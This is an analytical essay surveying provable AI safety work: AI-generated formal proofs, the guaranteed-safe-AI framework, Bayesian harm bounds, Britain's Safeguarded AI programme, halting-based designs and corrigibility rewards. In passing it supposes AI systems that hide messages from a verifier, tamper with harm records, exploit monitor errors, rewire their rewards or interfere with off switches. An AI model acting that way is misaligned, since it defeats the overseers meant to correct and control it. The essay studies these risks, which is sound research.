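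The next month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported results for ordinary software. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and tried to prove that no input could cause a crash.

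EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and that they assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Even with this size limit, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible fraction of them.

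According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. This is progress on the first item in Tegmark and Omohundro's list, because fewer bugs give an AI fewer ways to break into a computer.

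*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the software behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. They show, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly emphasised that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, but for Signal most of what people have to trust is the specifications and processor description, and mistakes there could make a valid proof worthless.

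Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, report the same shift in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system. Dickson expected this in 2024, when he granted that AI would probably help with proving theorems but doubted that it would help as much with modelling the world. So far the record supports Tegmark and Omohundro about proofs and doesn't yet contradict Dickson about models.

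None of this shows that a whole AI system is safe. Anthropic and Theorem had a ready-made requirement, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests and everybody agrees that a library shouldn't crash. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and nobody has written a comparable test for whether an AI system harms people.

The difficulty is greater for a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds them. An engineer could prove that this program never crashes, whatever the learned numbers are, but the same proof would apply to both a helpful model and one trained to deceive people.

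Tegmark and Omohundro foresaw this problem, which is why they wanted to replace neural networks with ordinary code before deployment. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same job. He and his colleagues then used Dafny, a language for formal verification, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. He called it a toy example. Nobody has done anything similar for a leading language model, and it isn't clear what the specification would be.

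## Guaranteed safe AI: bounds relative to a world model

In May 2024 Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and fourteen other researchers published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which set out what their proposals have in common. They called these proposals "guaranteed safe AI" and asked for a "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantee", which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. In both cases the guarantee is about a mathematical model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. This is much more modest than the absolute promise that the name suggests and the impossibility proofs refute.

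### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three components besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks how well the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how the patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food. The specification might require the chance of a dangerous drop in blood sugar over the next 24 hours to be below one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the AI's dosing rule meets that limit in the model.

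Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The specification encodes the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". This can be a proof, a probability bound, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds only in the limit, as computation or data grows) or something comparable.
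3. The world model covers every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

An appendix restates the definition formally:

- A policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right.
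- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier V is an algorithm that takes a policy and a world model and computes or estimates that number. Its answer is a set of values, such as a range.

A guaranteed safe AI system is then a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the pump, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability of a dangerous drop that the model allows. If the verifier bounds this probability between 0 and 0.8 in a million, the pump qualifies.

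The impossibility proofs would apply to a verifier that had to compute the exact number for every policy and every world model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models written in Turing-complete languages, so a model could contain HaltHarm, the program from the 2021 proof. But their verifier is allowed to estimate, and "somewhere between 0 and 1" is always a correct answer. HaltHarm would fail to qualify. The definition doesn't require anyone to solve an undecidable problem, and neither the main text nor the appendix mentions the halting problem or Rice's theorem.

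The formal version has a different weakness because it leaves out the third condition. In a world model where no action has any effect, every policy is perfectly safe, so every policy would satisfy the formal definition. The third condition excludes such models, but no verifier can check it, because a verifier only compares the AI with the model. Somebody has to compare the model with the world by other means.

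### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
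| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Fuzzing that sees only inputs and outputs |
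| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI, in parts that humans audit | Fuzzing that also looks inside the AI |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely trouble |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
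| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The definition also excludes a system with no specification, or one whose world model is only implicit in its training data. A system at the top of all three scales would provably do everything humans want in every possible world. Nobody in the group says this is achievable, and even if it were, the proof would cover one engineered system and wouldn't be a general safety test.

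The definition is looser than the scale of verifiers because it accepts an asymptotic guarantee, and the appendix permits a verifier that never finishes but keeps improving its estimate. For HaltHarm, a procedure could answer "harmless" at once, start running the inner program T, and change its answer to "harmful" if T stops. For every program and input, this procedure eventually settles on the right answer, changing it at most once. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because nobody can tell whether an answer of "harmless" is final. A guarantee of this kind is compatible with the impossibility proofs, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide today. Level 8 fixes this by requiring a verifier that reports how much it has left to check.

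### People, time limits and backups

Yudkowsky and Russell both needed an AI whose inner workings engineers understood. For Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier can examine each output before it takes effect. They compare this with older ideas for confining an AI to a box, which restrict the channels through which it can act, whereas their approach relies on verifying what the AI proposes.

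Human behaviour is hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a highly accurate model of it would amount to an AGI. They propose instead to specify a set of things people might do and require the verifier to check every one. For the insulin pump, the set might contain every pattern of eating, from fasting to very large meals, so the modeller needn't predict what the patient will eat. But people often take insulin shortly before a meal, and if the set includes taking the insulin and then skipping the meal, no rule that doses in advance will pass. The pump would have to wait until blood sugar rises, which is safer in the model but worse treatment for most patients. Adding possibilities to the set makes the guarantee more reliable but reduces the number of useful policies that meet it.

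A time limit makes verification easier. The pump might be allowed to run for 24 hours, after which it must pass a new check or switch to a safe mode. Meanwhile, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions and disables the AI if they diverge. The system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't be safely turned off.

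Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, describes a stronger form of this arrangement in an essay from the following year, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the "black-box simplex" architecture, a sophisticated controller operates alongside a simple, conservative one. The verifier checks that, for at least the next two steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the simple controller can recover. If that check fails, the simple controller takes over. The verifier doesn't have to show that the sophisticated controller is safe forever.

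Like the guard that stops an interpreter just before a harmful instruction, this never has to predict whether a program halts. It does need a working recovery procedure, and for some harms there isn't one. A backup controller can slow a car down, but nothing can retrieve a secret once the AI has sent it to a stranger.

### Errors that accumulate

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues work out what happens to a guarantee if the world model is sometimes wrong. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. If a proof shows that the AI meets the specification in the model, people should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least

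(1 − ε)^n.

| Chance of a model error per step | Confidence over 1,000 steps | Confidence over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 90% | Effectively 0 |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, a flawless proof about those 28 hours supports only 37 percent confidence, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's million rewrites. The proof guarantees nothing in the other 63 percent of cases, where the model errs at least once, though the chance of harm is lower than 63 percent because many model errors are harmless.

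The formula also requires ε to be the chance of an error at each step given that there have been none so far. If ε is instead the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps might all fall in different runs of the system. The guaranteed confidence after n steps then drops to 1 − nε, which is zero for a million steps with an ε of one in a million.

It is hard to see how anyone would get a trustworthy value of ε. Testing is no more practical here than for Yudkowsky's rewrites. At ten steps a second, engineers would have to watch for nine and a half years without seeing an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. The steps they watched would also have to resemble the ones the AI takes later. An AI that searches for plans the verifier will approve is likely to find plans for which the model is too optimistic, so the model may be wrong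 about those plans much more often than about ordinary events. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem for specifications as Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it), but it seems at least as serious for world models.

Shorter periods of operation improve overall confidence only if somebody uses the breaks to examine what happened and correct the model. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, a thousand steps leave 99.9 percent confidence that no error occurs, but a thousand such periods in a row bring it back to 37 percent.

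### A bound that doesn't need the right model

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the framework, has looked for a bound on harm that holds when nobody knows which world model is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a committee of equally wise people who hold different theories about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If every member estimates the chance that an action will cause harm, the highest estimate can't be lower than that of the member who is right. An AI that acts only when the highest estimate is acceptably low is therefore safe enough.

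Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the mathematical version weights them. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. The true theory has prior probability p. The AI uses the following procedure.

1. Rank the theories from the most to the least probable, given the data so far.
2. Keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
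3. Ask each of the remaining theories how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and take the highest answer.
4. Reject the action if that answer exceeds a chosen threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest answer is at least as high as the true chance of harm at every time and for every action the AI considers.

The proof depends on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the reciprocal of a theory's probability doesn't rise on average when the data come from that theory. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. Both theories start with probability 1/2, so the reciprocal for the fair coin is 2. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is fair falls to 0.357 and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the probability rises to 0.833 and the reciprocal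 falls to 1.2. These results are equally likely for a fair coin, so the average reciprocal is still 2.

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of growing twentyfold, buying the share and selling it at that point would make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption that the price doesn't rise on average. So with probability at least 95 percent, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior value. If α is smaller than that, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest probability of harm under any theory on the list is at least as high as the probability under the true one.

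Suppose three theories remain, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and under them the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1, 1 and 50 percent, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.7 percent, so an AI that goes by the average and tolerates a 1 percent risk will act. With α at 0.005, the third theory stays on the list and the bound is 50 percent, so the cautious AI refuses. Refusing avoids a 50 percent chance of harm if the third theory is true, but otherwise it means giving up an action that was probably fine.

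For 95 percent assurance, an α of 0.005 is low enough only if the true theory had a prior probability above 10 percent. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows which theory is true. Under a common choice of prior, a theory that takes k bits to write down has a probability of about 2^−k. For a theory of 1,000 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph, that is about 10^−301, so α has to be tiny for more realistic theories. With α that low, the list of theories may well include one that predicts disaster whatever the AI does. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and note that some simple theories might predict harm from harmless actions however much data has come in.

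They prove a simpler result for data consisting of independent samples from one fixed source. The AI can then consult a single theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After some number of observations, that theory's estimate is never below the true chance of harm. But the theorem doesn't give that number, so the guarantee is asymptotic and has the weakness described above. Also, an AI that acts doesn't collect independent samples, because its actions affect what it observes.

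#### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines how much each arm pays on average, and the AI learns about the string by playing. If a single payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking high payouts conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 plays, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

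With α close to 0, the AI rejected almost every action, so it earned little but seldom died. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and often died. Between these extremes, it did about as well as an AI that used the simple weighted average, sometimes earning less and dying more often, and sometimes the reverse. Because the 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at first, the theorem gives 95 percent assurance only if α is below about 0.00005, and none if α is above about 0.001. The AI evidently played well only when α was too high for the theorem to give useful assurance.

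The researchers also gave one AI the true chance of an explosion for each arm. Even this AI often died when it was allowed to take any action with a risk of up to 10 percent, because the limit applied to each action separately and the risk accumulated. Taking 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each carries a combined risk of 93 percent.

The theorem has other requirements that would be hard to meet outside a simulation. The true theory must be on the original list, and the AI must calculate the probabilities exactly. If the truth isn't on the list, the AI may settle on the theory that best predicts its data, and that theory can still be wrong about harm. If a neural network estimates the probabilities, the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

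They also consider an AI that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the instruments will record harm. While the instruments work, no data can separate the two theories, and with a small enough α, both stay on the list. Excessive caution is useful here because, if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the AI can avoid tampering even the first time.

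### Whether anyone can write the model

Critics such as Dickson doubt that anybody could model the physical world well enough for the guarantees that people most want. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. One of their three replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee gets weaker where knowledge is poor. This keeps the guarantee accurate, but a guarantee that the chance of catastrophe is at most 40 percent won't persuade anyone to switch the system on.

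Another argument is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it couldn't do in a world too chaotic to model. This isn't very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might propose. The AI's understanding of the world may also be spread over billions of learned numbers that no person could audit.

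Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. A regulator who reads that the pump's designers assumed no more than 150 grams of carbohydrate per meal can object to the figure, which nobody could do if the assumption were hidden in training data. But showing that other methods have the same problem doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI can solve it.

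Specifications raise similar difficulties. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one would need a definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice. It might be enough to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires finding the beliefs in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and writing specifications for a whole system instead of its parts. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to define formally than correct recognition of a pedestrian, which nobody can define.

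Ammann answers the critics by distinguishing a sound model from an exact one. A model that predicts the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if it does stay below 50, even though the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. She argues that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann accepts that this test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

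This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee requires simulating trillions of cells. But the model is sound only if it includes every way a sequence can do harm. For example, a sequence that codes for a toxin or a wheat disease can do great damage without entering a human cell.

Ammann also considers an AI that hides messages in its answers, for example in unimportant details of an engineering design. She proposes that the verifier require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This limit applies to each question, so an AI asked a thousand questions could pass on a thousand bits, enough for a short sentence.

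She says the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots or a general solution to AI risk. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to talk to directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible or that anyone will specify and verify safety properties that matter. He complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about AI in general when arguing that it is important. He likes the idea of run-time monitoring but says it would be pointless if people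 really had a guarantee.

He is wrong on that last point, since the guarantee assumes that the model is accurate and the monitor checks whether it is. His complaint about the two kinds of domain is harder to answer, because most of the cases in which Ammann expects success are not the ones that made people want a guarantee. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, sees it as several imperfect layers of protection and admits that this makes the name a misnomer.

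Dickson had gone further, writing that most advocates believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world. If that were right, the framework would come much closer to the absolute safety that Yampolskiy considers impossible. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who later joined the British programme described below, replied that this was neither accurate nor fair, and the framework's definition supports him. He pointed out that the specification can itself contain probabilities of harm and that the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero.

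Yampolskiy doesn't seem to have said publicly whether his results refute guaranteed safe AI. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he describes his research question as "Can we actually create 100% safe systems?" Dalrymple and colleagues would presumably answer no, since they ask for a bound and state the assumptions behind it. Yampolskiy also reasons about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which is probably beyond the range of capabilities that Ammann has in mind. He could therefore accept all of the framework's claims and still reject it as too weak, because he holds that partial safety isn't enough when human survival is at stake. That disagreement would be about how much risk to accept, which no theorem about programs can settle.

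### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, designed and directed the programme. On the original programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA promised a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to assess and limit the risks of other AI agents. It aimed to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

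The plan had three parts: mathematical languages and tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use them, and applications. ARIA (2024) opened the first call for proposals with £3.5 million for the tools. The researchers working on the theory have to write a single definition of the modelling languages, about as long as a dissertation. For the applications, ARIA chose nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

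In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

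The following year ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems. It had hoped to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with far less risk than through an open chat interface. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from an AI that people can use without it, so the plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current programme page, says that the rapid progress of AI has falsified that assumption.

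Ammann took over as programme director in 2026 and published a new plan in May. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable gatekeepers. She writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents write software and control systems that come with proofs. Part of the money goes to tools that help people inspect the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs.

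By December 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. They are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Of the earlier applications, ARIA gives most prominence to the start-up HASH's project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and picked out the most promising uses, which it is now building and testing with companies. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not yet announced a leading AI system that does dangerous work behind a gatekeeper with a proven bound on harm.

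## Designs restricted until safety can be decided

In guaranteed safe AI, the AI can be any program, and the verification happens outside it. A few researchers restrict the AI instead. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is safe, and look for a narrower class of systems whose safety can be decided. Their proposals therefore don't conflict with the impossibility proofs. The open questions are whether that class contains anything useful, and how much a verdict of "safe" means within it.

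### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, define a judge as a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns "true" for its output on every input. Their informal proof that no algorithm can recognise aligned models follows Turing's. A model could run any supposed verifier on its own code, and then misbehave exactly when the verifier classified it as aligned.

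Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build alignment in from the start instead of looking for it in finished models. They would start with a finite set of models and operations that they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many systems this way, and the record of how they built each one would serve as proof that it is aligned.

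The logic is sound, but nobody has the base operations it needs. The paper's main example is an ordinary neural network, built from additions, multiplications and a few other simple functions. Each of these takes a fixed time, so any finite combination of them also halts. Alignment doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole in this way, because a helpful network and a harmful one can use exactly the same operations with different learned numbers. The only desirable property that the paper builds into an output is that a cat detector's confidence lies between 0 and 1.

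Aligned parts can also combine into a system that isn't aligned. Suppose a judge approves any change of up to 10 percent in a patient's insulin dose. An operation that raises the dose by 10 percent is aligned, but running it twice raises the dose by 21 percent, which the judge would reject. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, report the same problem for whole agents, which can each be provably safe alone and still cause harm together. So engineers would have to prove that every permitted combination of parts is aligned.

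Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the judge checks every output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects an output, the system releases a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The combined system is aligned by the judge's standard, whatever the model computes, as long as the model and the judge both always finish. This works like the guard that stops an interpreter before it runs a harmful instruction, except that it checks a model's answers.

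The design's safety then depends on the judge, which the paper assumes already exists. Melo and colleagues call obtaining one the main difficulty in practice. The closest existing things are models trained to predict human ratings and classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers. Both learn from examples, so nobody can prove that they agree with the ideal judge. Some inputs may also have no safe substitute output. For example, a car's control system can't safely output nothing at full speed.

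#### What halting settles

If a system always halts, one can find out whether it behaves well on a particular input by running it and showing the output to the judge. Guaranteed halting doesn't in general make alignment itself decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does. For any program T, one can write a program called Delay that accepts a whole number n, runs T for n steps, and prints an insult if T has stopped or a greeting if it hasn't. Delay halts on every input, and it prints only greetings if and only if T runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether such programs ever misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem.

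Alignment becomes decidable if the inputs also have a fixed size, as they do in the neural network example. A network that takes L bits has 2^L possible inputs, so a checker can try them all. For a 100-byte message, that is about 10^241 inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable, and give 2^80 as an example of a manageable number. At a billion checks a second, even 2^80 checks would take one computer about 38 million years.

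A language model stops after each answer because the surrounding software enforces a maximum length. When it runs in a loop as an agent, it can run forever. The paper's remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of rounds. But the counter also has to apply to the agent's tools. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent, built like HaltHarm, that makes at most two requests. It first asks to run T and, if T stops, asks to run a dangerous program. A limit of two rounds doesn't help predict whether the agent will make the second request.

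Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable if there are limits on the agent's memory, the size of each stored value and the running time of its tools. Removing any one of these limits makes safety undecidable again. For example, an agent with room for only two entries in its memory can still count for ever if one entry can hold a number of any size. The result also requires an algorithm that recognises dangerous programs, which is something like the missing judge.

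Melo and colleagues would also give the AI a reason to stop. Its utility would be R − C, where R is the reward for the state it has reached and C is a cost that rises with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. Those two conditions don't guarantee that the AI will stop. Suppose the reward at step t is 10 − 2/t and the cost is 11 − 1/t. Stopping at step t is then worth −1 − 1/t, which is −2 at step 1, −1.5 at step 2 and −1.1 at step 10, so the AI always does better by continuing. The exponential cost they suggest for practical use avoids this problem if rewards are bounded. It still works only on an AI that maximises this utility, whereas a counter that cuts the power works on any AI.

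The system can no longer run for as long as its task might require and, if it has a judge, can no longer release its output freely. The paper's title overstates the benefit, but its conclusion includes the caveat that guaranteed halting doesn't make a system aligned.

### Agents that always ask

A time limit doesn't stop an AI from doing harm while it runs, or from starting another program that outlasts it. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses both problems in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi's goal is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch or press it unprompted, creates only agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise does its task.

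Nayebi first proves that no single reward produces all of this in every environment. For instance, an AI that could rewire itself to receive more than twice the largest legitimate reward forever would do so. The proposed AI instead adds up five separate rewards, weighted so that the higher ones always take priority. The example weights below meet the paper's conditions.

| Component | Reward | Example weight |
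|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as usable as before, down to −1 if it doesn't | 6 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the AI says is true, −1 otherwise | 5 |
| Low impact | 0 if the AI keeps other options open, −1 if it doesn't | 4 |
| Usefulness | From −1 to 1, depending on how well the task goes | 1 |

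If the AI acts without approval, it loses 2 × 10 = 20 points for deference and gains at most 10 for truthfulness, 4 for low impact and 2 for usefulness, or 16 in total. Waiting is therefore better by at least 4 points, whatever the task. By the same reasoning, telling the truth beats lying by at least 4 points, and a low-impact choice beats a high-impact one by at least 2.

In Russell's off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants, and it stops deferring if the human makes too many mistakes. Nayebi's AI defers regardless, because it values deference most. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that this design meets the criteria for corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences.

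The drawback is that the AI asks even when asking is a mistake. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, for example, a robot that always asks does worse than one that sometimes acts alone. An AI that always asks also depends on getting good answers. Nayebi proves that a perfectly corrigible AI can do steady damage if its overseer approves everything.

Nayebi calls this the first implementable framework for corrigibility. But *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) had already described a safety layer that makes a utility-maximising agent corrigible. The paper includes a working simulator and proofs that cover a large set of non-hostile environments.

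#### When the AI learns its rewards

Nobody can write these five rewards as exact formulas for a real system, so the AI would have to learn them. Nayebi bounds the resulting risk in terms of ε, which is the planner's shortfall from the best achievable reward plus four times the largest error in the learned total. For a single decision, the probability that the AI acts without approval, lies or makes a high-impact choice is at most ε times the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. With the example weights, that sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. If the shortfall and the largest error are both 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the probability of a violation is at most 5 percent.

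The bound is weak because it depends on the largest error in the learned reward. In the paper's abstract, Nayebi describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average of squared errors, but the proof assumes that the learned reward is nearly right in every possible situation. If a learned reward were exact in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and wrong by 20 points in the other, its mean-squared error would be only 0.04, but the bound would be useless because ε would be at least 80. An AI that searches for high rewards is also likely to find the situations in which the learned reward is too high.

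Trouble may arise even earlier, when the AI learns its utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* finds that a layered utility for shutdown is difficult to learn from preference data, even if the supervisor is fully rational, because the more common case in the data dominates what the AI learns. It proposes representing the layers as a ranked list of separate utilities.

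Over many decisions, the guarantee becomes much weaker. The proof uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. Each margin has to exceed the most that all later rewards could be worth, or the AI might break a rule now to gain more reward later. With the example weights, γ has to be below 1/27. No choice of weights allows γ to reach 1/9, so the AI has to give very little weight to anything beyond its next step. This limit arises because the margin for low impact is always smaller than its own weight, and the five weighted rewards together can be worth more than four times that weight.

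Nayebi gives a looser limit, allowing γ up to one third, and suggests clipping the rewards to allow higher values. But if the designer clips each step's total reward to between −b and b, no margin can be larger than 2b, and once γ is at least one half, later rewards can be worth at least that much.

The bound on violations also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step. If γ is below 1/9, ten steps multiply the permitted error by more than 400 million. The paper also gives a guarantee of net benefit to humans over several steps, if the AI's worst expected usefulness is at least as high as the best possible usefulness. This requires the two to be equal, in which case the formula allows no error. So for an AI that makes many decisions, the theorem is informative mainly when the AI learns and plans perfectly.

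#### The decidable island

The design requires every agent that the AI creates to inherit the same five rewards. But a hacker could overwrite them, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check if an agent will do harm after an attack. He proves that no algorithm can do this for every agent, since the hacker could have turned an agent into a program like HaltHarm, which does harm only if another program halts.

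Nayebi then finds what he calls a "decidable island" by limiting the safety check to a finite horizon of H steps. An agent counts as safe if the probability that it breaks the rules within those steps is exactly zero. The checker runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and estimates how often it breaks the rules. Nayebi concludes that a computer can decide safety in this sense quickly, with only a small chance of error.

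Safety within H steps is decidable, since a checker could, given enough time, try every possible sequence of random choices. The quick test doesn't decide it, because it passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent that breaks the rules in a tenth of its runs will usually pass. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. An agent could guess the answer to a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and do harm only if the guess is right. If the puzzle has one solution, the agent does harm about once in 10^30 runs, and no realistic number of trials would distinguish it from an agent that never does harm.

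The paper also offers a zero-knowledge proof, meant to show that an agent is safe without revealing anything else. But in the construction, the developer sends nothing and the checker runs the whole test alone. The checker therefore needs access to the agent, so the construction doesn't show how a company could keep its model secret from the checker.

Nayebi's AI can't act on its own judgement, and any certificate for it expires after H steps. Within a single decision, the argument from the weights is clear and correct, and it holds however clever the AI is. But it assumes the AI maximises these five rewards, which today's language models don't do. Nayebi suggests approximations for these models, such as measuring deference by the probability that the model stops generating text.

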